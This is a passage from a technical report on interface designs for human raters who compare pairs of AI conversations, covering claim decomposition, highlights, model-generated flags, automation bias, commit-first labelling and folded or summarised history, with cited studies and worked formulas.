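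The gain was larger, at 6.4 points (p = 0.006), when Shi and colleagues left out the 22 participants who reported full certainty. This fits their argument that breaking a judgment into parts helps most when the judge is uncertain. The result is weaker evidence than the main one because participants reported their certainty after choosing, so the interface may have affected that certainty.

A smaller study tried to separate the contributions of the features. Thirty-six people made three comparisons with each of three versions:

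| Version | Accuracy | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 66.7% | 4.31 |
| Without links | 65.7% | 3.94 |
| Without relevance shading | 63.0% | 3.81 |

Usefulness ratings differed significantly between the versions. In 108 comparisons per version, participants chose the correct label 72 times with the full interface, 71 times without links, and 68 times without shading. One more correct label with links is no evidence that linking corresponding claims makes people more accurate, even though participants said the links helped them.

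The texts also limit how far the results carry over to long conversations. All 160 participants judged the same ten tasks, so the study measures variation among people much better than variation among texts. Shi and colleagues kept only conversations of one or two rounds, removed topics that needed expert knowledge, and chose answers of similar length. The two answers in each pair followed the same query, so participants never had to compare replies to different questions. Longer tails would also crowd the display. At seven sentences a turn and three claims a sentence, a tail with five assistant turns would produce more than a hundred claims on each side.

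Shi and colleagues warn that DxHF suits comparisons of facts and tasks better than judgments of coherence, tone or style, which depend on the whole text. One participant said the danger of the tool was that "you do not read the text as a whole". This weakness would matter more for pairs of dialogues than it did in the study, because the quality of a long conversation depends heavily on coherence across turns. The models that split and shade the text can also introduce bias, so the original answers stay available.

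### Highlights in summary evaluation

Checking a summary against its source is like comparing two tails, because in both tasks the rater has to find the passage in one text that bears on a statement in the other. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting that passage helps. They planted errors in 50 statements from summaries of science-fiction stories about 5,000 words long, then asked raters whether these and 50 unaltered statements were true to the story. Each rater saw a given summary with no highlights, with highlights from the best automatic method the researchers had found, or with highlights they had chosen by hand.

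| Highlights | Accuracy | Kappa | Median seconds per statement | First five statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 | 115.6 |
| Automatic | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. Neither accuracy nor agreement improved, even with highlights chosen by hand. With accuracy at 93% there was little room for improvement, whereas the raters of Shi and colleagues started from 61.6%. The time column shows that highlights saved a lot of time on the first five statements and almost none later, because by then the raters knew the story. A rater who gives one label to a dialogue pair and moves on to the next is always in that early stage, so highlights could save more time on preference labels than they did on whole summaries.

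The highlights helped least when a statement was wrong. No sentence in the story supports a false statement, so the software marked something irrelevant and the raters had to search the whole text. Almost all the five raters whom Krishna and colleagues questioned afterwards had used the search function. Most said they could not have relied on the highlights alone, and the researchers recommend that raters read the whole source. Unmatched turns in a dialogue pair raise the same difficulty. If only one conversation appears to contain a warning, the rater has to read the other to be sure the warning is missing.

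The automatic method was also unreliable. Krishna and colleagues compared eight ways of finding the sentence that best supports a statement. The best one put the right sentence among its top three in 61% of cases, and the next best did so in 47%. An interface that links turns or claims by meaning will probably make similar mistakes, and a rater can lose more time to a wrong link than to a missing one.

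Splitting the text into small units did better than highlighting. When raters judged each clause of a story summary as true or false and researchers averaged the answers, the standard deviation between raters was 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 18.5 when raters gave the whole summary one score. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the whole-summary scores came from other raters in an earlier project and averaging many yes-or-no answers smooths out individual slips. Still, judging clause by clause also reduced the spread on summaries of medical papers, from 11.8 to 7.3. This supports the idea behind DxHF for questions of fact, but a preference between two conversations is harder to build from judgments of their parts, since one serious error can outweigh twenty good claims.

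An earlier experiment seems to favour highlights. Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos (2019), in *HighRES*, asked ten crowdworkers to highlight what mattered in each of 50 BBC articles, up to 30 words each. Other workers, with or without a heat map of the highlights, then scored short summaries of the articles from 1 to 100 for recall (containing all the important information) and precision (containing only important information). The heat map widened the gap between two summarisation systems from 4.0 to 6.5 points on precision and from 1.8 to 5.5 on recall.

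Hardy and colleagues also conclude that highlights improve agreement, but their numbers support this only weakly. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation divided by the average score. With highlights, this ratio fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for the better system's recall, while the average score rose from 41 to 50. Multiplying the two suggests that the standard deviation grew by about a sixth, so the raters' scores may have been further apart than before. For summaries written by journalists, the ratio hardly changed on precision and fell slightly on recall.

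The workers who made the heat map's highlights agreed little about what was important, with an average kappa of 0.19. Raters who see the same highlights may give similar scores because the highlights influence them, even if the highlights are wrong, and the experiment had no reference answers to reveal this. Linking corresponding turns carries less of this risk than marking what is important, because raters still decide what matters.

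### When raters do the marking

Raters can also mark text themselves. Gooding and colleagues worked with six trained annotators at Google who had spent at least six months choosing the best of five summaries of an article. After asking them what was hard about the job, the researchers built a more readable interface in which clicking any word highlights every occurrence of it in the article and all the summaries. The annotators judged 500 documents on the old interface and 500 on the new one, with three judgments per document.

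Mean pairwise kappa between annotators fell from 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one, although it rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. Highlighting is only one possible cause. The annotators had months of practice on the old screen and none on the new one. Their task was also harder, since they now ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked instead of choosing one. Gooding and colleagues name both confounds and say that they cannot separate them. The two screens also used different batches of documents.

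The highlighting tool itself is unlikely to explain the 0.13 drop in agreement, because the annotators used it so little. The six annotators highlighted 1,836 words in total, or little more than one per judgment. One of them accounted for 509, and another highlighted none. The one who highlighted none was also the only one whose agreement with the others did not fall, but that annotator had started with the lowest agreement and so had the least room to fall. The new task and the unfamiliar screen are more plausible causes of the drop.

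All six annotators nevertheless said the highlighting was useful, including the one who never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees feel they should praise a new tool. The same caution applies to the satisfaction scores for LLM Comparator and the usefulness ratings for DxHF, although online participants have less reason to please a researcher than employees have to please their employer.

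About 64% of the words that the annotators highlighted were nouns, which suggests that they mostly checked whether a person, place or thing in a summary also appeared in the article. In a dialogue pair, the same kind of search could also find matches in the turns before the conversations diverge. If a rater clicked "drill" in conversation B, the interface would highlight the word in the tenant's first message, provided that the shared prefix was still on the screen.

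In a more recent experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators read pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a source document. The annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for each, and then chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. CH-Wang and colleagues say the increase was small because careful reading and weighing already take up most of the time.

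The four annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, but hardly at all on which passages to mark. They marked about five passages per answer, nearly all of them dislikes. Because they weren't asked to mark every fault, two annotators could share a view of an answer and still mark different sentences. CH-Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite the disliked passages, and training on the rewrites produced better models than training on the annotators' choices between answers. They did not test whether people choose better between two answers if they mark passages first.

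## Pointing raters to flagged turns

A flag marks a turn as important, whether or not it differs between the two conversations, while a difference mark shows only where they differ, not whether the difference matters. In the study-room pair, a flag could mark the sixth turn of conversation B, where the reply breaks the landlord's ban on drilling. A flag could also mark the tenant's first message, which mentions the ban but would get no difference mark because it is the same in both conversations.

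Flags can be wrong in ways that difference marks cannot. A rater can check a difference mark by glancing at the two texts, but checking a flag means judging the turn. Flags also affect the turns that don't have one. A rater who sees three flags among sixteen turns may conclude that the other thirteen are harmless. (The pale text that DxHF uses for less relevant claims works like a flag in reverse and carries the same risk.)

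### Where flags come from

Some flags come from rules. Software can flag every assistant turn that contains a link or follows a failed search, or every user turn with words such as "not allowed", which often introduce a constraint. Raters can see why a rule flagged a turn, and the rule works the same way every time. But a rule catches only the cases its author thought of. A rule that looks for "not allowed" would miss the constraint implied by a tenant who writes that the landlord hates holes in the walls.

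A language model can read both conversations and flag the turns that matter, including those with contradictions that no word list would catch, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

Flags can also come from earlier raters. *EduCoder* (Ashraf, Malamut and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool for annotating classroom transcripts in which people attach notes and flags to individual lines. One person's flags may be idiosyncratic, so a team may want to pool several people's. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) did this with highlighted words in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*. They scored each word by dividing its number of highlights by the number of workers who had highlighted that document. They then highlighted only the words that scored at least 0.33, using a stronger colour for higher scores, and left the rest of the text visible. If the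 same rule were applied to turns with five raters, a turn flagged by one rater would stay plain, and a turn flagged by four would appear at 80% strength.

A flag may be a coloured bar beside the turn or an entry in a list of turn numbers at the top of the screen. It may come with a reason, such as "conflicts with turn 1". The most forceful version scrolls the rater to the flagged turn, skipping the turns above it.

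### Good and bad highlights

Nobody appears to have tested flags on pairs of long conversations. The most systematic experiment on good and bad flags, by Ramírez and colleagues, used a simpler task in which online workers read one document at a time and answered a yes-or-no question about it. The questions were whether the study in a scientific abstract involved older adults, whether it involved technology for online social interaction, and whether an Amazon review was about a book.

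Workers first answered the questions and highlighted the passages that supported their answers. Two of the researchers then sorted the 2,722 highlights into good, suboptimal, neutral and bad, and counted the good and suboptimal ones as useful. Bad highlights were passages that could lead a reader to the wrong answer. Another 1,337 workers, each working under one of six conditions, then gave 14,085 answers. In four of the conditions, 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents had useful highlights and the rest had neutral or bad ones. The fifth showed the pooled highlights, and the sixth, the baseline, showed none.

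| Question | Median accuracy, baseline | Median accuracy, 100% useful | Median seconds, baseline | Median seconds, fastest condition with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults? | 67% | 78% | 12.8 | 12.4 (pooled) |
| Social technology? | 67% | 67% | 32.5 | 18.5 (0% useful) |
| Book review? | 94% | 94% | 15.6 | 9.5 (100% useful) |

Useful highlights did not make workers significantly more accurate than the baseline on any question. Accuracy rose 11 points on the older adults question, but the six conditions did not differ significantly there (p = 0.51). Poor highlights lowered accuracy on some questions. On book reviews, workers in the 33% condition did worse than those in every other condition. On the technology question, workers in the 0% condition were significantly less accurate than those in the 100% condition.

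The damage is clearer in workers' answers about individual documents, which Ramírez and colleagues measured with F1. This score is 1 when workers make no mistakes and drops when they accept irrelevant documents or reject relevant ones. On the technology question, the baseline scored 0.72, documents with good highlights scored about 0.73 to 0.74, and documents with bad highlights scored between 0.18 and 0.55, depending on the condition. Some of that gap may come from the documents themselves, if confusing abstracts were more likely to get bad highlights.

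Workers decided significantly faster than the baseline on two of the three questions when every document had useful highlights. A second experiment used long abstracts, 83% of which had useful highlights. Median decision time fell by 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, when each page held six abstracts, and by 34%, from 31.5 to 20.7 seconds, in a version with more but shorter pages. Median accuracy stayed at 67% throughout. The highlights also made the job look easier. Among workers who got the six-abstract version, 41% went ahead with it when it had highlights, compared with 23% when it did not, so the two groups may have differed in determination.

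On the technology question, however, the fastest workers were those whose highlights were never useful. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these workers learned to ignore the highlights and looked elsewhere in the text. But if that were all, they should have taken about as long as the baseline, 32.5 seconds, and they took 18.5. They may have put in less effort after finding the highlights useless.

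A third experiment replaced the workers' highlights with those of three algorithms. Between 18% and 62% of the machine highlights were useful, depending on the algorithm and the question, and F1 was below the baseline for all three algorithms on every question. The algorithms date from 2019, and current models would choose better passages. But one of the algorithms, a question-answering model, looked for a supporting passage even in abstracts unrelated to the question, so software that flags turns still needs the option of flagging none.

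### The recall that flags need

Even good flags will sometimes miss the turn that decides a pair. Let d be the probability that a rater with no flags notices the decisive flaw. Let d1 be the probability when a flag marks the flaw, and d0 the probability when the flaw has no flag but other turns do. The recall, R, is the share of decisive flaws that the flags mark. A rater with flags notices the flaw with probability R·d1 + (1 − R)·d0, so flags help only if

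R·d1 + (1 − R)·d0 > d

or, solving for R, if R > (d − d0)/(d1 − d0).

With invented values of 0.6 for d, 0.9 for d1 and 0.4 for d0, recall has to exceed 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If flags elsewhere did not distract the rater, d0 would equal d and any recall above zero would help. For more careful raters, who notice 80% of flaws unaided, the threshold doubles to 0.8 if d1 and d0 stay the same, because a flag raises their detection rate less and a missing flag lowers it more.

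A change in d changes label accuracy by half as much, because a rater who misses the flaw and guesses still picks the better conversation half of the time. Raters who notice 60% of flaws give 80% correct labels, and raters who notice 73% give about 87%.

The condition matters only if d0 is lower than d. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) gives some reason to think so. In that study, domain experts worked on texts that software had already partly annotated, and could accept, change or reject each annotation. The experts kept the software's errors in check but took less initiative. Raters who did the same would be more likely to miss a flaw that wasn't flagged.

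### How often models find the faulty turn

Researchers have recently begun to measure something close to R. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several models pass work to each other. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. With a recall of 0.142, the illustrative rater would notice 47% of flaws with flags and 60% without them.

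Newer models do much better. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 transcripts of AI agents as correct, neutral or wrong, then asked 20 models to do the same. The best model, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, matched 81.6% of the labels but found the first wrong step in only 65.8% of transcripts. The first figure is higher partly because every step that depends on a mistake also counts as wrong, so a model can label most of a failed transcript correctly without finding where it went wrong. The best models found the first wrong step in 65.6% of the transcripts of long conversations with a user.

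These figures only roughly indicate recall, because the model also succeeds by reporting no errors in an error-free transcript. If R were 0.66, the illustrative rater would notice 73% of flaws, compared with 60% unaided.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the test closest to comparing a pair of dialogues. Each item is a pair of whole conversations about the same source document, one of which has a single flaw planted in one turn. There are seven types of flaw, such as contradicting an earlier claim or, as in the study-room pair, forgetting an early instruction. A model scores only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the faulty turn and the type of flaw.

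Tang and colleagues rated 21 models and all the pairs on one scale with the Bradley–Terry model, treating each attempt as a match between a model and a pair. The ratings are Elo points, as in chess, so the probability of a fully correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((pair's rating − model's rating)/400))

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a rating of 1959, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini has a rating of 1342. In the hardest type of pair, the assistant answers an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant. These pairs have a median rating of 1525, so the formula gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a 92% chance of success on a typical one and GPT-5.4 mini a 26% chance. The easiest pairs contain a needless refusal or an invented answer. Their median rating is 849, and GPT-5.4 mini has a 94% chance of success on a typical one. A flagger's recall therefore depends heavily on which faults the conversations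 contain.

Real pairs would be harder in some respects. The models were told that each pair had exactly one flaw, whereas two ordinary conversations may have several small faults or none. Tang and colleagues also removed the hardest 5% of pairs, because many of these had doubtful labels. Weak models had particular trouble identifying the type of flaw, and the weakest overpredicted "evasion" by 41.6 percentage points. A flag from a weak model may therefore mark the right turn but give the wrong reason.

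Knowing that a conversation failed makes it easier to find the turn that caused the failure. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) studies a question game in which an assistant narrows down what a user has in mind and sometimes misreads an answer. When the user rejects the assistant's final guess, the paper's method considers everything the user could still have meant and finds which earlier readings would have ruled out each possibility. A reading that rules out many likely possibilities gets a high probability of being the mistake. At the highest error rate tested, the method ranked a misread answer first in 74.4% of failed games, against 62.8% for the best alternative. Raters usually have no such rejection to use, but a user's complaint in the last turn gives a similar clue.

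### Misses and false alarms

A model that rarely flags anything has low recall and few false alarms. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) tested how well models detect frustrated callers in calls to clinical voice agents. On 55 short turns, models given the transcript missed frustration 18 to 23 times and raised at most 5 false alarms. Two of the models given the audio had similar numbers of misses and false alarms (11 and 11 for one, 17 and 15 for the other). The models in Fan and colleagues' test also tended to label steps correct.

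Designers can raise recall by asking for more flags, but false alarms add up quickly when most turns are sound. For example, if one pair in four has a decisive flaw, and a flagger with a recall of 0.66 wrongly flags 5% of sound turns, then 100 pairs with ten assistant turns each would get about 16 correct flags and 49 false ones. Only one flag in four would be right. In the study by Ramírez and colleagues, workers in the 33% condition saw a similar mix of good and bad highlights and had the lowest accuracy on book reviews.

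The break-even condition accounts for this drawback only through d1, which falls if raters stop looking at flags, as they probably will after seeing many false ones. A false flag on the better conversation can also lead a rater to choose the worse one.

### When raters follow the machine

People tend to accept a machine's suggestions, even when these are only meant as an aid. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked online workers to label quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Each quote could have any of 20 labels, such as "stress, fear and uncertainty", and five people labelled each of 200 quotes in every condition. The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels listed below the quote, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggested labels already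 highlighted among the answer options.

When the screen showed GPT-4's suggested labels, a majority of the five workers chose 81% to 87% of them, compared with 40% in the control group. All five workers chose 38% of GPT-4's labels when the interface highlighted them in advance, compared with 8% in the control group. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them.

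Workers were no faster with suggestions, averaging 54 seconds per quote without them, 78 seconds with a list, and 66 seconds with highlighted options. At least some of the extra time may have gone to an additional question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Workers with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed the comprehension checks about as often as the control group.

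The task has no reference answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. It does show that a model can score higher when it is evaluated against labels that its own suggestions influenced. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's majority labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

The same problem may affect the labels that Fan and colleagues used to test models. Their annotators could see labels from three language models, and pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps. A separate group labelled 100 transcripts without the models' help and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels mostly made the work easier and did not introduce much bias. But two people who see the same suggestions will agree more often, so the 89.1% is not an unbiased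 baseline, and bias could explain part of the five-point gap.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*) had reference answers, so they could look separately at the questions the model got wrong. They are a different team from the one behind DxHF. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including whether an agent's plan was safe and which of two replies in a conversation was better. One kind of help showed raters up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table gives the majority answer of three people.

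| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Pre-filled parts (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gained where the model was right | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| Accuracy lost where the model was wrong | 16.1 points | 14.4 points |
| Share of items the model must get right to break even | 69% | 56% |
| Share it did get right | 65% | 63% |
| Overall change in accuracy | −0.8 points | +2.0 points |

The third row applies the break-even condition with the model's accuracy in place of the recall. Sonnet's help fell just short of the threshold and Gemini's exceeded it, which matches the overall results. The overall changes are small, but people did much worse with help on the items that the model got wrong, where a human check matters most. They were right on about 36% of these items without help and on 21% or 22% with it. With help, they also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans, 81% or 85% instead of 90%.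 The groups took part in separate studies with no record of random assignment, so other differences between them may explain part of this.

The wording of a flag may matter as much as its position. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) compared nine versions of an AI fact-checking assistant with no assistant, on sentences the AI was unsure about. Versions that showed the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. The version that showed only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and people did no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

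For conversations, this suggests that a flag on the screw-in rails should show the tenant's sentence about drilling beside them, without labeling the reply as wrong. The rater would still have to decide whether the two conflict. This extrapolates from single sentences, where the evidence comes from the web rather than from a distant turn in the same conversation.

Such help may also stop being useful. When Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of raters later, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than no help. Raters who label conversations for months may likewise stop benefiting from flags.

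### Judging first and seeing the flags second

A commit-first procedure is one way to keep the machine from influencing the rater. The rater reads the pair without flags and records a choice. The interface then shows the machine's notes, and the rater can keep or change the choice. The team stores both the initial and final choices.

EduCoder can have annotators judge a transcript before they see a model's notes. An administrator decides for each annotator whether the notes appear during the work, only after the annotator has marked a transcript as complete, or never. A comparison exercise can follow, with questions about where the annotator's notes differ from the model's. Ashraf and colleagues tried the tool with 18 educators and asked how willing they were to use it, but did not measure whether judging first improved anyone's annotations. The research project PrivacyAlign also has people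 judge first.

The break-even condition shows the attraction. A rater who has already judged the pair unaided cannot overlook a flaw because of flags elsewhere, so d takes the place of d0 and the probability of noticing the flaw becomes

R·d1 + (1 − R)·d

This is higher than d for any recall above zero, provided that d1 is higher than d. With the same illustrative numbers:

| | Recall 0.142 | Recall 0.66 |
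|---|---|---|
| No flags | 60% | 60% |
| Flags from the start | 47% | 73% |
| Commit first, then flags | 64% | 80% |

The formula assumes that raters read just as carefully when they know notes are coming, but some may not. It also assumes that a flag works as well after a choice as before it, although people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given. A false flag can still lead a rater to abandon a correct choice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide first, but Shi, Christ and colleagues say this approach still needs to be tested on tasks like theirs.

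Commit-first also gives up speed, the one benefit that Ramírez and colleagues clearly found. The rater has to read the whole pair before any flag appears, and then read the notes as well. A team that mainly wants to save time would have to show flags from the start and accept the risk that raters neglect unflagged turns. If better labels matter more, the team could show the flags and notes only when the rater and the model choose differently. That would save time on the other pairs but leave any mistake that the rater and the model share uncorrected.

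## Folding earlier turns and replacing them with summaries

A **folded history** is a group of earlier turns that the interface collapses, usually into a single line, and that the rater can click to open. Folding is a compromise between showing the whole shared prefix, which takes time to read, and hiding it, which removes evidence. An interface can also replace the earlier turns with a summary, so the rater sees some of the turns' content without a click.

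### What to leave open

Folding follows the design principle of **focus plus context**, which means showing one part in detail and keeping the rest on screen in reduced form, so that readers know it exists and can get to it. Code editors do this when they collapse every function except the one the programmer is working on.

The fisheye view, a method from the 1980s, gives every item a degree of interest and shrinks the items that score low:

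interest = importance − distance from the focus

In the study-room pair, the focus is the sixth turn, where the two conversations diverge. Suppose a designer measures distance in turns and opens every turn with an interest above zero. With invented importance scores, the shared prefix looks like this:

| Turn | Content | Importance | Distance | Interest | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tenant: small study, no drilling | 6 | 5 | 1 | open |
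| 2 | Assistant asks for the size | 1 | 4 | −3 | folded |
| 3 | Tenant: two metres by three, 200 books | 4 | 3 | 1 | open |
| 4 | Assistant proposes a layout | 1 | 2 | −1 | folded |
| 5 | Tenant asks which shelves to buy | 3 | 1 | 2 | open |

A screen that keeps only the last few turns open folds the others by distance alone, as if every turn were equally important, so the ban on drilling would be the first thing to disappear.

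A model that scores turns by importance can give the deciding turn a low score, which would leave it folded. A cruder rule that needs no model is to keep every user turn open. This keeps most constraints visible, because users usually state them, but it would still fold a search result showing that a flight is sold out.

The wording of the folded line also affects whether raters open it. "5 earlier turns" gives them no reason to click, whereas "Tenant describes the room and one restriction" does. A line that seems complete, such as "Tenant wants shelves for a small study", may make raters feel well enough informed to leave the rest closed.

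Folding can reduce the loss in the earlier invented example, where hiding the prefix gained 5 points of accuracy on ordinary pairs and lost 40 on context-dependent ones. Suppose that a share q of raters opens the history when the pair requires it, and that these raters then judge as well as if they had seen everything from the start. The loss on context-dependent pairs shrinks to 40(1 − q) points, and folding pays off as long as the share of such pairs is below

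5 / (5 + 40(1 − q))

The limit is about 11% of pairs if no raters open the history when they need it, the same as for hiding the history. It rises to 20% if half of them do and 38% if 80% do.

An interface can require raters to open the history before they submit a label. This doesn't ensure that they read it, and it wastes time on pairs they could judge from the diverging turns alone. Asking a question about the folded turns is a stronger check but takes even longer.

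The software can record which turns each rater opened, and whether this happened before or after the choice, without adding work for raters. The team can then separate labels made with the history from labels made without it. Simply comparing the two groups can mislead, because raters probably open the history more often on hard pairs.

Label Studio's *Multi-Turn Evaluation*, the template with separate criteria for turns and conversations, implements focus plus context. A transcript column lists every turn, with a dot showing whether the rater has scored it. Clicking an assistant turn opens it in the main reading column, below the user message before it. The rater can highlight passages there and score both the turn and the whole conversation in a panel on the right. If a rater opened the sixth turn of study-room conversation B, the main column would show the question about shelves and the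 answer about rails. The ban on drilling would be five rows up in the transcript column, and nothing would direct the rater to it.

The template saves scores for the conversation and for each turn, along with any passages the rater highlighted. It doesn't record which earlier turns the rater revisited, although a team could add this by editing the code. It also shows one conversation at a time, so a team would have to adapt it for dialogue pairs. Potato's *Dialogue and List Annotation* describes a simpler display that shows every turn and shades alternate ones. Raters can hide their own notes on a turn in a drawer, but the documentation doesn't mention a drawer for the turns themselves.

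### How much history raters need

There seems to be no controlled trial of folding earlier turns when raters compare two conversations. The closest evidence comes from raters who judged single replies. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) took 40 conversations in which one person recommends movies to another and varied how much of each conversation raters could see before judging one reply from the recommendation stage. The conversations typically have 10 or 11 messages of about 14 words each.

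Raters answered two questions in separate tasks. For relevance, they decided whether a recommended movie matched what the user had asked for, yes or no. For usefulness, they rated the reply on a three-point scale and could also see the user's next message. Three online workers judged each reply on each question in every condition, and 78 workers took part across the whole project. The figures are Cohen's kappas, averaged over the raters:

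| Earlier messages shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three (partial context) | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven (full context) | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Agreement on relevance rose with each addition of context, but agreement on usefulness was highest with partial context and lowest with full context. Siro and colleagues attribute this drop to conflicting evidence. Suppose a user says they have seen a movie, the system later recommends it, and the user replies that they will watch it. Raters who see the whole conversation disagree about whether the earlier statement or the reply counts for more, while raters with less history see only a satisfied user. Some of the higher agreement with partial context may therefore come from raters all lacking the same information.

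With only 40 replies, the kappas are imprecise. For two raters and 40 yes-or-no items, a kappa of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.13, and a third rater reduces this only somewhat. The increase from 0.53 to 0.61 could easily be chance, while the increase to 0.70 is more convincing.

Raters without context were also more lenient on both questions, since they had no evidence of a fault. In a comparison, this leniency favors only the conversation that conflicts with the missing history, so a hidden constraint can reverse a label. It would cancel out if it applied equally to both conversations.

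The amount of context changed the labels as well as the agreement between raters. The relevance labels from the no-context and full-context conditions matched for 61% of replies, compared with about half expected from coin tosses. The usefulness labels matched for only 15%, compared with about a third expected from random choices among three ratings, so the two displays probably led raters to systematically different answers. A team that changes its display halfway through a project could mistake such a shift for a change in the models.

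### Substitutes for the history

In a second phase, Siro and colleagues went back to showing only the current exchange and added a substitute for the earlier messages. There were three kinds:

- The user's first request, which a simple rule found by looking for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me".
- A summary by GPT-4, which had instructions to keep it to about half the length of the conversation.
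- A statement of what the user wanted, also by GPT-4, such as a sentence beginning "the user wants".

| Substitute | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| User's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 statement of need | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters agreed more on both relevance and usefulness when shown the user's first request than when shown the full conversation. A summary by GPT-4 raised agreement on relevance a little, from 0.53 without context to 0.60, and did not change agreement on usefulness. GPT-4's statement of the user's need gave no higher agreement on relevance than showing no context, and lower agreement on usefulness.

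How well the first request works depends on the data. Users in this collection tend to want the same kind of movie throughout, so their first request contains most of what a rater needs. The rule would have worked for the study-room pair because the tenant mentions the ban in the first message, but it would have failed if the tenant had waited until the third turn to mention it. Siro and colleagues recommend language models over simple rules for conversations where preferences change.

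High agreement also does not show that these labels are accurate. The experiment has no reference answers, because nobody asked the original users what they thought of the replies. When raters judged usefulness from the GPT-4 summary, their labels matched those from the other substitutes more often than when they judged it from the first request. Siro and colleagues conclude that raters who saw the first request may sometimes have agreed on the wrong label.

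Raters saw better summaries than GPT-4's raw output, because the researchers replaced 15 that named fewer than two-thirds of the movies in the conversation and checked a 30% sample for coherence. The conversations were also very short. Ten or eleven messages of 14 words make about 150 words, or some 40 seconds of reading, so a half-length summary saves at most 20 seconds. Siro and colleagues say that the substitutes reduced annotation time but publish no timings. A summary would save much more time in a long conversation but would also have to leave out much more.

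Other evidence on using summaries as context for rating is limited. *CIG* (2026) covers judging how much new information each contribution adds to a group discussion, which requires knowing what the group has already heard. In one session, summaries built from a store of extracted facts brought ratings closer to one author's ratings, and they did about as well as summaries written from the transcript.

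### History as a list of preferences

A list of what the user wants can replace the whole conversation history. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Huawei designed such a format, IterChat, in *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues*. Their annotators record a user's current preferences as pairs, such as "price: less than $50", rather than comparing conversations.

In an ordinary multi-turn conversation, the annotator must read everything and track each preference as the user adds, changes or drops it. IterChat shows the annotator only a list of the preferences so far and the latest exchange. If the list contains a price limit and the user says "I like red", the annotator adds the colour and keeps the price limit.

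One professional annotator and three temporary ones each labelled 288 items in both formats:

| | Full conversation | IterChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for 288 items | 4.08 hours | 2.92 hours |
| Time per item | 51 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Exact match with the reference | 73.42% | 84.37% |

An exact match requires every preference in the answer to be right. Annotators with IterChat took 28% less time and made about 41% fewer errors. (Wang, Liu and colleagues give the gain in exact match as 11.95 points, but their own figures differ by 10.95.)

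The result supports the idea that a good record of the history can both save time and reduce mistakes. But the task was easier than comparing two conversations, because the annotators were updating the list and it already contained most of the answer. If they worked through the full conversations first, practice may also account for part of the gain.

The lists were also unusually reliable because, for the team's food-preference data, GPT-4 wrote the multi-turn conversations from the lists, and people then corrected the conversations. With real conversations, a person or a model would have to extract the list, which is hard. Given two worked examples, GPT-4 got every preference right for only about a third of the multi-turn food conversations.

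Mistakes can also accumulate when each list builds on the previous one. If each update had an 84% chance of being fully correct and nobody repaired earlier mistakes, only about 42% of lists would still be correct after five updates.

### Where summaries go wrong

Siro and colleagues and Wang, Liu and colleagues used old models in their experiments, and newer ones write more complete summaries. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations and measured the summaries' completeness (the share of a conversation's key facts that appear in the summary) and faithfulness (the share of the summary's facts that the conversation supports).

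| | Completeness, all conversations | Completeness, customer service | Completeness, meetings | Faithfulness, all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 80.2% | 36.5% | 96.3% |
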